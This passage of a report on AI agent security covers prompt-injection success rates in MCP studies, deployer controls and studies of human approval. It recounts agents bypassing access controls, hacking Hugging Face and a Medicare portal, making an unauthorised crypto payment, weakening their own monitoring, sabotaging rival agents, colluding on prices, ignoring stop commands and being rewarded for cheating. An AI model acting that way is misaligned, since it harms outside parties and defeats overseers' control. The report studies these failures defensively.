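An often-repeated statistic is that attacks succeed 78.3% of the time when an agent is connected to five MCP servers. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, credits it to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, and links to Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*, which also credits Unit 42. The figure actually comes from Maloyan and Namiot. The mix-up may have happened because Unit 42 published a separate study of attacks through an MCP feature that lets servers request text from the application's model.

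In Maloyan and Namiot's experiment, the attacker already controlled one of the connected servers, and the agents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which were old models even when the study appeared in January 2026. The success rate rose with the number of servers:

| Connected servers, one of them compromised | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.8% |
| 2 | 58.4% |
| 3 | 67.1% |
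| 5 | 78.3% |

The share of attacks that failed shrank by about a fifth with each added server, as expected if every server gave the attacker another chance. The trend is plausible, but the 78.3% figure applies only after an attacker has taken over a server, so it is not the chance that a company with five ordinary servers will suffer an attack.

Maloyan and Namiot also compared MCP with direct function calls, using the same tools and attacks. Overall, attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time with direct calls and 52.8% with MCP. For attacks that spread from one server to another, the rates were 19.7% and 61.3%. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) restates similar figures and limits them to the agents, tools and MCP settings in the experiment. The size of the gap is surprising because a model reads a tool's result as text either way. The way the test applications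 presented the servers may explain part of the gap, so another team should repeat the comparison with current models before anyone concludes that MCP itself doubles the risk.

Their results on separating servers are more useful to a deployer. With no barrier between servers, 61.3% of cross-server attacks succeeded and agents completed 94.2% of tasks. When users had to approve each transfer of data between servers, 31.7% of attacks succeeded and agents completed 87.4% of tasks. A complete ban on transfers reduced successful attacks to 8.7%, but agents then completed only 61.8% of tasks. Under such a ban, the retailer's orchestrator could not use ledger data in an email, so it could not settle the invoice dispute. User approval depends on people reading each request, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that tired users may simply click "Allow".

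### Tests on models from 2026

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with the same agent software, 16 MCP servers and 25 types of attack. Each type had five versions, and each model faced each version three times, for 3,375 trials in total. The main trials were run without scanning inputs or tool results, so the only protection against hostile text was the model's own judgement. On average, 64.4% of attacks succeeded.

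In a separate study, Birhan and colleagues tried eight of the attack types with two scanners, each a second model that can block text. One read the user's request, and the other read tool descriptions and results. The table shows success rates for the most capable models in the test:

| Model | All 25 attacks, no scanners | Instructions hidden in files, no scanners | Eight attacks, no scanners | Eight attacks, both scanners |
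|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45% | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 74% | 93% | 85% | 50% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82% | 100% | 88% | 45% |

The second column is closest to the tampered delivery note, and its results show very large differences between models. But those percentages come from only five scenarios, and the three repeats of each add little evidence because Birhan and colleagues set the models to vary their answers as little as possible.

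The overall averages are harder to interpret. Some attacks succeeded every time because they targeted the connection or the client software, where the model has no influence. One type of attack counts as successful if the agent reveals its list of tools, which is far less serious than leaking a password. Two small models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters each, had lower average attack success rates than GPT-5.5, perhaps because they often failed to carry out the attacker's request.

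The scanners cut the success rate from 80.6% to 41.2% on average. But they read a tool's description only once, when the server registered it, so they missed later changes. They read a tool's result only after the tool had run, so they could keep a hostile reply from the model but could not recall an email the tool had already sent. The exact reduction is uncertain because each version ran only once in this part of the study. A company would also need to know how often such scanners block legitimate work.

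*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) reported much lower figures, though it did not focus on MCP. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked and defended against each other over several turns, and 11.43% of 945 attacks succeeded. Results varied widely between models. Opus revealed a secret in 9 of 15 attempts, compared with 1 in 15 for each of the others. Only Gemini accepted forged authority in the initial trials, in 8 of 15.

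Measured success rates also depend on how attacks are scored. For the same six attack types, Birhan and colleagues found a success rate of 83.3% when a language model judged the results and 76.7% when fixed rules did. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) warns that the labels used in an MCP security test can partly determine its reported outcomes. A company choosing a model would learn more from the results for attacks that its own agents could face than from an overall success rate.

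### The NSA's guidance and OWASP's list

The NSA published its guidance on 20 May 2026, according to the agency's announcement. It describes MCP as promising but still maturing and gives nine recommendations:

1. Choose MCP projects that somebody still maintains, and review their code.
2. Separate components and data by how far the organisation trusts them.
3. Check the values in every tool call, including whether they make sense for the task.
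4. Run tools in sandboxes with the least access they need.
5. Sign messages and give them expiry times, so that nobody can alter or replay them.
6. Treat each tool's output as untrusted before passing it on.
7. Log every call, with its values and the identities involved.
8. Keep an inventory of servers and install security updates.
9. Scan the organisation's own network for open or unauthorised servers.

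Most of these recommendations are established practice for any networked software. The sixth is more specific to agents, and the NSA cautions that security products for inspecting MCP traffic are still immature. The guidance predates the July 2026 version of MCP. Its warning about stolen session IDs matters less now that the maintainers have removed sessions, but its warnings about access tokens, approvals and logs still apply.

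OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software security risks, has a list of ten for MCP. It is still a beta version:

| Risk | How it could affect the retailer |
|---|---|
| Token mismanagement and secret exposure | An access token for the ledger ends up in a log |
| Privilege escalation through scope creep | Nobody withdraws a temporary permission to post credits |
| Tool poisoning | Someone alters the mail server's tools to mislead the model |
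| Supply chain attacks | A library inside the mail server contains hostile code |
| Command injection | The ledger server runs text from an invoice as a command |
| Prompt injection | The model obeys a sentence in a delivery note |
| Insufficient authentication and authorization | The ledger server answers anyone who finds its address |
| Lack of audit and telemetry | Nobody can establish which agent sent an email |
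| Shadow MCP servers | A developer connects an unapproved server to the live ledger |
| Context injection and over-sharing | One clerk's data appears in another clerk's task |

Reviewers can use the list as a checklist, but OWASP gives no figures for how often each risk causes harm. Neither document measures how much its recommendations reduce successful attacks.

### Who is responsible for security

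Critics say that MCP's designers put function before security. VentureBeat argues that they made authentication and authorization optional because they expected companies to add their own controls, and that companies did not. Padilla calls the gap structural because MCP began with local servers, which the operating system partly protects, and the easiest way to put a server online still leaves it open.

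According to TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol*, the maintainers leave consent, privacy and tool safety to whoever builds the applications and servers. In later versions, they have closed specific security holes, for example by tying each access token to one server.

The critics are right that the first version of MCP had no authorization rules, and the current version keeps them optional. New rules also did little for many existing servers. The scan by Zhou and colleagues appeared 14 months after OAuth entered the specification, and two-fifths of the servers still had no authentication. The OAuth rules do standardise how callers prove who they are, for servers that adopt them, as the table of versions in Dhamsania's article shows. Dhamsania is therefore wrong to write that MCP never standardised this.

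Default settings may matter more than either side's principles. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found no open servers on Smithery, a hosting platform that requires a login for every server, while 35% of servers hosted elsewhere were open. The study describes seven open servers, so the second group probably had only about 20. Even so, the result supports Padilla's proposal that developer kits turn authentication on by default, and the maintainers' view that the existing protocol allows a secure login when the company running the server requires one.

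The maintainers have the stronger case on prompt injection. Maloyan and Namiot argue that MCP's flaws are architectural, and they designed an extension to the protocol that reduced the attack success rate from 52.8% to 12.4%. But they say most of the remaining attacks came from instructions in content that the agent had good reason to retrieve, and they concede that no protocol can solve this problem. With the extension, 8.7% of cross-server attacks succeeded, the same rate as under a complete ban on transfers between servers, although they say the extension normally asks the user before allowing one. The extension may therefore leave many tasks unfinished.

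It is harder to settle how to secure locally installed servers. According to SoftwareSeni's *MCP Server Security*, the security company OX Security argues that with more than 200,000 server instances in use, nobody can expect every developer to write the same safety checks. Anthropic declined a proposal to restrict local servers to a list of pre-approved commands. Such a list would block some attacks, but somebody would have to maintain it, and a malicious program that got onto the list could still do harm.

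In one case, the maintainers' advice contributed to the problem. In March 2025 they recommended Dynamic Client Registration, the self-registration feature they have since deprecated. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 OAuth servers, chosen because they supported the feature, and found flaws related to it in 96.6% of them.

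## What failure studies and incident reports show about reliability

Agents also fail when nobody is attacking them. Some researchers study these failures by reading traces of failed test runs. Other evidence comes from incident reports, which describe single events but involve real companies, websites and data.

### What went wrong in failed runs

Much of the later work builds on *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025), which lists 14 ways that teams of agents fail. The list, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) lists ChatDev, CrewAI and AutoGen among the seven.

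Expert raters who labelled a sample of the traces reached a kappa of 0.88, which is close to perfect agreement, so people can apply the categories consistently. A language model labelled the full collection, so the totals may include the model's mistakes.

| Class of failure | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 42% | An agent disobeys the task description or repeats a step |
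| Misalignment between agents | 37% | An agent ignores another's input or fails to ask what a request means |
| Checking | 21% | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result |

*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes these shares to an analysis of more than 200 traces, so they probably come from an earlier, smaller version of the collection. They are shares of all failures, so they don't show how often a team fails.

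The term "multi-agent failure" can also be misleading, because a single agent can repeat a step or stop too early. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the list to a different set of agents. Repeated steps accounted for 15.7% of failures in that study, compared with 1.9% for ignoring another agent's input and 0.8% for withholding information. Many failures in multi-agent systems may therefore have little to do with how the agents work together.

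MAST fits less well when a system's agents belong to different parties. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems used to develop MAST shared an orchestrator and a workspace, whereas agents from different parties each keep their own information private. Three of MAST's failures, including step repetition, do not arise in that setting. Other failures do arise that MAST does not cover, such as choosing an agent because of how its description is worded, or never discovering that an agent has a needed ability. Both could affect a company that looks for partners' agents through A2A agent cards.

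Later researchers have also tried to find which agent and which step caused a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several methods. For one, AgenTracer, researchers replayed failed runs with changes and planted errors at known places in other runs, then trained a model on the results to locate faults. Most of these methods use the trace without a map of which agents communicate with which.

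### When every agent does its part

A team of agents can fail even if none of them makes a mistake. In a forecasting experiment in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents worked one after another, and the later ones never checked whether the earlier ones had found substantial evidence. The team produced a confident forecast anyway.

The furniture retailer could lose money in a similar way on invoice 4471, which bills it for 40 chairs although its warehouse counted 36:

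1. The orchestrator asks a ledger agent for the quantity on the invoice. The agent returns 40.
2. It asks the supplier's agent for the quantity on the delivery record. The agent returns 40, the number that the driver loaded.
3. It asks a third agent whether the two figures match. The agent answers yes.
4. It tells a fourth agent to email the supplier according to that answer. The agent accepts the full $6,000.

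Every answer is correct, but the retailer has agreed to pay $600 for four chairs it never received because the orchestrator did not ask for the warehouse's count. Testing the four agents would not reveal the error, and more reliable agents would give the same answers. To catch it, someone has to compare the final decision with what the retailer wanted to know, which was how many chairs arrived.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* argues more generally that checks on each component of a complex system cannot replace a check on the whole. The shares in the table are approximate because one rater could attribute a failure like the one in the example to how the orchestrator divided the task, while another could attribute it to the missing final check.

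### Anthropic's experiments on groups of agents

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) distinguishes two ways for an agent to deal with another. It can call the other agent like a tool, with a well-defined request and result, or deal with it as a peer that keeps running, has its own goals and is neither its superior nor its subordinate. The researchers found that current agents work efficiently when they call other agents like tools but have trouble dealing with them as peers.

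They gave groups of Claude models a series of tasks:

| Set-up | What happened | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Four agents with different facts vote on two options | Groups followed the facts that everyone knew and chose wrongly | Claude Mythos 5 groups were right in about 85% of 400 episodes, other models in 17% to 36% |
| Three agents receive contradictory orders for one program | The agents sabotaged each other | Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 episodes; most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement |
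| Three to eight sellers set prices | Sellers agreed on minimum prices by the third round | Anthropic gives no number of runs |
| Agents share a limited job queue | Agents flooded it with automatic requests | In one run, it accepted 117 of 2.4 million requests |

In the voting task, the facts all the agents shared supported the wrong option, and each decisive fact was held by only one agent. That agent had to recognise that its information mattered, and the others had to accept it. Most models did worse than a coin toss because discussion drew them towards the shared evidence. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so most of the loss came from splitting up the information.

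The sabotage experiment assigned three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language and at first unaware of the others. All the models soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own code as another agent's. Some runs ended peacefully, and in many of these the models removed the malicious code, apologised and asked for a person to decide.

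The 98% figure does not reflect some of what happened before the truce. In some runs, Mythos 5 agents first locked the other agents out, then restored their access. In several others, the agents held a performance contest between the three languages and the losing agents gave up, although their users had not agreed to this.

When the sellers could exchange private messages, they explicitly agreed not to undercut each other. Without private messages, they still matched prices to the penny by reading public listings, which Anthropic also counts as collusion. The written agreements are much stronger evidence of collusion than the equal prices, which alone would not prove it, since competition between identical sellers should also lead to a single price, close to cost.

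Similar models also tend to make the same choice at the same time. In one test, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the name "mvp-game-loop" for a new branch of a software project. Duplicate names are easy to fix, but the same tendency can lead many agents to make the same bad decision.

The older models coordinated worse in larger groups. When groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based game, the share of proposed code changes merged into the shared program fell steeply with group size for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts mostly by having each agent work in its own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and got their changes accepted. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

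Teams did better when their members did not depend on each other. A group of 45 agents searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws and found 266, using 27 million tokens. Agents working without coordination found 21, using 6.5 million. But about half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas that the uncoordinated agents had to search. Within those areas, both sets of agents found a similar number of flaws per token.

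Cemri and colleagues argued in 2025 that better models alone would not remove all the failures they had listed, because a badly organised team can fail even if its members are capable. Anthropic's results partly support this. The newest models settled conflicts and shared code much better than the older ones, but groups of agents running the best model still made worse choices than a single agent with all the facts.

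### How far the experiments apply to companies

The sabotage rates apply only when several agents have contradictory orders and administrator rights on the same machine, with nobody watching for up to four hours. Giving each agent its own limited permissions would prevent much of this behaviour. The conflict itself is less artificial, because Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use, although it does not say how often that happened. At the retailer, one department's agent might keep reordering chairs while another's keeps cancelling the orders to stay within a budget.

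Anthropic also expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they run on different models and have different information. Competing companies would then make fewer identical mistakes, but the benefit would be smaller inside a company that uses one model throughout. The job queue is probably the set-up closest to ordinary business, since many systems have limited capacity and an agent can repeat a request far faster than a person.

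Most company systems resemble Anthropic's first kind of arrangement, in which one agent calls another like a tool. Most teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used fixed workflows, which leave agents little room to negotiate. The results on peer agents matter more when agents from different companies work together, because an orchestrator can send a supplier's agent a simple request but cannot control that agent's goals.

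*Agents of Chaos* argues that existing safety tests for agents are often too constrained and hard to map to real deployments. Such tests could understate risks as well as overstate them. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* names three incidents involving groups of agents outside experiments, including one in which agents pressed an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code. It concludes that agents that are safe individually are often not safe as a group. Three prominent incidents can show that this happens, but they are not enough to show that it happens often.

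### OpenAI's published cases

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI began publishing regular reports of its own agents' misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six cases, which *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) describes as models hiding mistakes or making up data. By 16 October, the company had listed 19 cases. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the earliest dates from January and the latest from 6 October, but most happened in May or June and came to light months later.

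Two of the June cases show how an agent can exceed its task without any instruction to do so:

- One agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had refused its request. It found a way around the access controls. Its written reasoning several times questioned whether this was ethical.
- Another made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. It had found the wallet's details in public and reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

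Training may help explain such behaviour. The automated grader in the hospital case marked some of the agent's answers wrong and others right, but did not consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data. Forlini quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that a grader that misses cheating rewards it, so the model cheats more often. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

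In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the main attack from 8 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July, after an alert from an internal monitoring tool.

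OpenAI has also described cases in which agents weakened their own monitoring, which can make later misbehaviour harder to find.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent doing research on medical spending broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia. It had first failed to get non-public data from another Australian body. Documents that the government later gave to parliament provide an unusually exact timeline, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out:

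| Date | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of it | 92 |

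A flaw in the portal let visitors send it commands through the public page without a password. The agent used this flaw to read parts of the program's files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file. OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or passwords. Government investigations were still under way when Compton (2026) reported OpenAI's finding in *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website*.

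OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of what it described as billions of training and evaluation runs. It then took at least 29 days to notify Services Australia. The email went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where it sat unread for about 36 hours. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI apologised for both the access and its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

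The breach involved an internal agent that lacked the usual safeguards of public models and that no customer had deployed, so it is a poor guide to how often a company's customer service or accounting agent will misbehave. It is better evidence about detection, because OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach despite having its own records of the agent's actions, and the portal's owner did not notice until OpenAI wrote to it.

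### Failures in products and daily use

Two incidents in 2025 involved MCP servers that customers were already using. In one, Asana, which makes project management software, launched an MCP server in May and discovered in early June that a bug could have exposed one organisation's data to users at another. Asana took the server offline and told the affected customers. The server had failed to keep customers' data separate. The MCP message format did not cause the fault, and no attacker was involved.

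In the other incident, someone unconnected with the email company Postmark published a package called `postmark-mcp` on NPM. According to Postmark, the publisher built up trust over 15 versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added code that secretly copied users' emails to an outside address. Security researchers exposed it in September 2025. If the retailer had installed that version, its emails to suppliers would have arrived normally, with no sign of the extra copy visible to the clerk or available to the model.

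Many failures are more mundane than these. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a catalogue of 63 incidents from production deployments in which agents ran in endless loops, retried without limit or used up their token budgets. Such failures rarely make the news, but companies may be more likely to encounter them.

### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Public data are not enough to calculate how often agents cause incidents, because they include neither the number of incidents nor the number of runs.

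The count of incidents is certainly too low. On 4 September 2026, outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged not disclosing the episode. Later that month, Parekh's *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood* (2026) cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

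To illustrate with invented totals, suppose OpenAI's review covered 2 billion runs. Its 19 published cases would then be one in about 105 million runs. If the same runs contained 20,000 episodes, the rate would be one in 100,000, about a thousand times higher. The retailer could learn little about its own agent from either rate, because training runs differ from invoice work and the episodes differ in how much harm they do.

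Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. Most of OpenAI's cases date from May and June, but that may reflect which months it searched most thoroughly, or how many agents it was running then. A company that improves its monitoring will probably report more incidents even if its agents behave better.

Reports can still establish that a failure can happen, what it led to and how long it went unnoticed. They can explain its cause only as well as the surviving records allow. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep information such as an agent's tool use and written reasoning for investigators. In one of its examples, an agent with remote access made changes that left its user's computer unusable. Without a record of the commands, an investigator could not tell whether the model chose a harmful command or a tool carried out a harmless one badly.

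### Which failures a better protocol could have prevented

In the table below, "permissions" includes network access and the freedom to install outside software. Most cases have more than one cause, so the middle column is a judgement about which mattered most.

| Case | Main cause | What a better protocol could have done |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer's four correct answers | Orchestration | Nothing, since every message was accurate |
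| Groups that overlooked a decisive fact | Model | Nothing, since the agents could already share the fact |
| The flooded job queue | Orchestration | Given the queue a standard way to make agents wait |
| Agents with contradictory orders | Orchestration and permissions | Helped them find each other sooner, without settling whose order counted |
| The cryptocurrency payment | Model and permissions | Nothing, since the agent used a wallet nobody had given it |
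| The Medicare breach | Model and permissions, with a flaw in the portal | Nothing, since the agent exploited the portal itself |
| Asana's data exposure | Protocol implementation | Little by itself, though shared tests might have found the bug |
| The false Postmark package | Permissions | Shown who published the server, if users checked |

The rows are not a random sample, so counting them would not show which cause is most common. They do show where a standard has any influence. MCP and A2A apply when an agent uses a connection set up for it. In the Medicare and cryptocurrency cases, the agent found its own way to something nobody had offered it, so better rules for tool calls would not have stopped it. Blocking its access to the live internet would have stopped it, and OpenAI has since blocked that access during training and evaluation.

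Asana's case is the clearest failure of an MCP server, but a stricter specification might not have prevented it. The July 2026 version of MCP already requires servers to apply access controls, and a developer trying to comply can still implement them incorrectly. A shared test that logs in as one customer and requests another's data would be more likely to catch such a bug before launch.

A verified publisher's name would have shown careful users that the Postmark package did not come from Postmark itself. Those who installed it anyway would have had little reason to check it again, because the first 15 versions sent their email as promised.

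## How deployers supervise these systems, and whether it works

Better protocols would have prevented few of these failures, so companies that deploy agents need their own controls. In one of the most detailed public accounts, last revised in February 2026, Microsoft's IT and security departments describe how they govern the MCP servers used inside the company. The furniture retailer could apply much the same controls to the dispute over invoice 4471.

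### Before the agent makes a call

The retailer would start with a register of what is allowed, listing the ledger server, the mail server and the supplier's agent, each with a named owner. At Microsoft, a server's owner has to declare what its tools do, what data they touch, how callers log in and where the server runs. Security, privacy and responsible-AI reviewers then decide whether to approve the server. Whenever an application connects to it, the application compares the tool descriptions with the approved ones and blocks the call if they have changed. A reviewer could have rejected the false Postmark package, but new code could still get through if the tool description stayed the same.

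A register also cannot cover a server that a developer starts on a laptop without telling anyone. Microsoft says it aims to detect such servers automatically. The main drawback is that every server must be reviewed, so people have to wait before using it. To reduce the delay and the reviewing work, Microsoft varies the controls with the risk. According to its guide *Governing AI agents at scale* (2026), agents that only retrieve information get light governance and those that automate work get more. The guide says less technical employees may build only the first kind, although its own list makes one task-completing tool available to all roles.

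Each agent also needs its own identity. If the orchestrator logs in to the ledger under its own account on behalf of a named clerk, the ledger's log can show both the orchestrator and the clerk, and the retailer can suspend the orchestrator's account without locking out anyone else. According to Duraphe's *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, the July 2026 version of MCP lets IT staff grant and revoke agents' access through the identity system they already use for employees. An identity doesn't show whether the agent did what the clerk wanted. Somebody also has to create, own and delete every account, which is a lot of work for a team of 1,000 agents that exists for a day. If the agents all share one account, nobody can tell from the log which agent did what.

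Access tokens limit what an agent can do with its identity. Microsoft's servers expect tokens with short lifetimes, narrow permissions and one named recipient, so a stolen token or an agent's mistake can do less harm. But permission to read usually covers the whole ledger, including other suppliers' prices. A token for invoice 4471 alone would solve that, but the ledger server would have to support such tokens and the agent would have to request a new one for every invoice.

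### While the agent is working

Microsoft recommends putting every remote MCP server behind a gateway that checks callers' identities and permissions, limits how often they can call, and logs what they do. Microsoft's *Enterprise Patterns* adds a catalogue of approved servers and a firewall that blocks unapproved destinations. The retailer's gateway could block any email to an address other than the supplier's, and any credit above $500.

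A gateway that checks calls one at a time can still miss a leak that takes two permitted calls, such as reading other suppliers' prices and then emailing them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. To catch such a leak, the gateway would have to track what the agent had read during the task. InfoQ's *Securing MCP in Production* argues that companies need controls beyond the gateway, for example where the tools run. Servers on employees' own machines may bypass the gateway. The gateway also adds a delay to every call, and if it fails, all the agents behind it stop.

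Some calls then go to a person for approval. Microsoft's applications ask by default before an agent writes, deletes or changes settings. At the retailer, the clerk would see the email to the supplier before it went out and could stop the agent from accepting the full $6,000. Each request takes the clerk's time and delays the task.

The retailer could also cap the task at, say, 30 tool calls and $2 of tokens. Many of the builders Pan and colleagues studied keep runs short, and Microsoft uses rate limits and budgets to expose agents stuck in a loop. A cap won't stop a harmful call made before the limit is reached. It can also cut off useful work, as in Yang and Shi's customer service experiment, where conversations that reached a token cap accounted for most of the team's losses.

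### After something goes wrong

The trace lets the retailer find out why a task failed. Microsoft wants to log every tool call, use of data and permission decision with identifiers that link them, but says it is still "working toward" this. Traces take up storage and can leak private data, so Microsoft masks sensitive contents. Traces are also of little use if nobody keeps or reads them. In a survey of 203 developers who use programming agents, only 20% said they logged or audited the agents' actions (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026, *From Delegation to Action Approval*).

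A stop control has to work outside the model. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox anyway, and did not stop when told to. Microsoft has off switches in both the application and the gateway, and its staff rehearse using them. Staff can also block an agent from making changes while still letting it read, but someone has to notice a problem before using any of these controls.

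Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has done. The retailer's accountants can reverse a mistaken credit with a second entry, but they cannot recall an email. Delaying every outgoing message by ten minutes would give the clerk a chance to cancel it. Once the supplier has acted on an email, the retailer needs the supplier's cooperation to undo the result.

Microsoft reports faster reviews, fewer unregistered servers and quicker incident handling, but gives no figures. It also sells many of the products it uses for this work. Its account is therefore weak evidence of how much harm the controls prevent, though it is a good guide to what a large company considers necessary.

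### How carefully people check requests

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code. New users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed.

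That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The figures show that experienced users pay some attention, but not whether they catch dangerous actions.

The same study classified 998,481 tool calls by customers who build their own systems on Anthropic's models. About 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound because the classifying model sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when they had none. People were less involved in complex tasks (67% of calls) than in the simplest ones (87%).

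When Claude Code asks for permission, users nearly always give it. Anthropic has reported acceptance rates of 93% and, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 97%. A high rate does not prove that users are careless, since a careful reviewer would also accept 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission requests. However, they may also reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach.

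An experiment can test whether people approve permission requests out of carelessness or because the requests are safe. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a programming study and, at one point in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

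The automated reviewer also stopped all but six of the 143 commands that the testers refused. In this test, using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, which is 0.6 percentage points more than the automated reviewer stopped alone.

Anthropic ran the study while preparing to make its automated reviewer the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they probably took less care than they would have at work. Part of the decline over a session may have occurred because people who click quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner and so make up more of the later responses. Even so, real users would have to be several times as careful as the testers to match the automated reviewer.

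Yan's experiment gave people a better chance. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Each request described the action in plain language.

| Who decided | Requests per person | Total time | Unrequested actions blocked |
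|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, on every action | 18.0 | 142 seconds | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the participant | 10.0 | 120 seconds | 53.9% |
| Rules the participant had set in advance | 10.9 | 129 seconds | 39.6% |

In the second design, the model sent all seven unrequested actions to the participants for approval, and they approved 46% of them. In the third design, participants could set rules in advance to "always allow" or "never allow" an action, but they chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules and then mostly said yes when asked. Yan added participants to this group after the random assignment, which makes its result a little less certain. Some approvals may have been sensible. For example, most participants allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few travellers would mind.

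Developers who review code carefully don't necessarily review permission requests carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve without a close look (70%) than those who did not (43%). The sample was not random and the developers described their own habits, so the comparison shows a pattern but doesn't establish its cause.

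Poor approval requests are part of the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave them too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what the script does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that requests to run a single command, the most common kind in real products, give users the least information.

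*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that human approval only works if the person can see independently what the agent is doing. The retailer's clerk might read every word of an email confirming delivery of 40 chairs and see nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, the clerk would need to see the warehouse's count of 36 beside the email, taken directly from the warehouse system rather than the agent's summary.

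### How many requests a large team would send

Yan's participants took 142 seconds to make 18 decisions, or 7.9 seconds per decision. The table shows how many people would have to review requests without a break if a company ran 1,000 agents, as Anthropic did for its Fermat proof, and each agent made 30 tool calls an hour. It gives the number of reviewers at 7.9 seconds per request and at a more careful two minutes.

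| Calls sent to a person | Requests per hour | Reviewers at 7.9 seconds | Reviewers at 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
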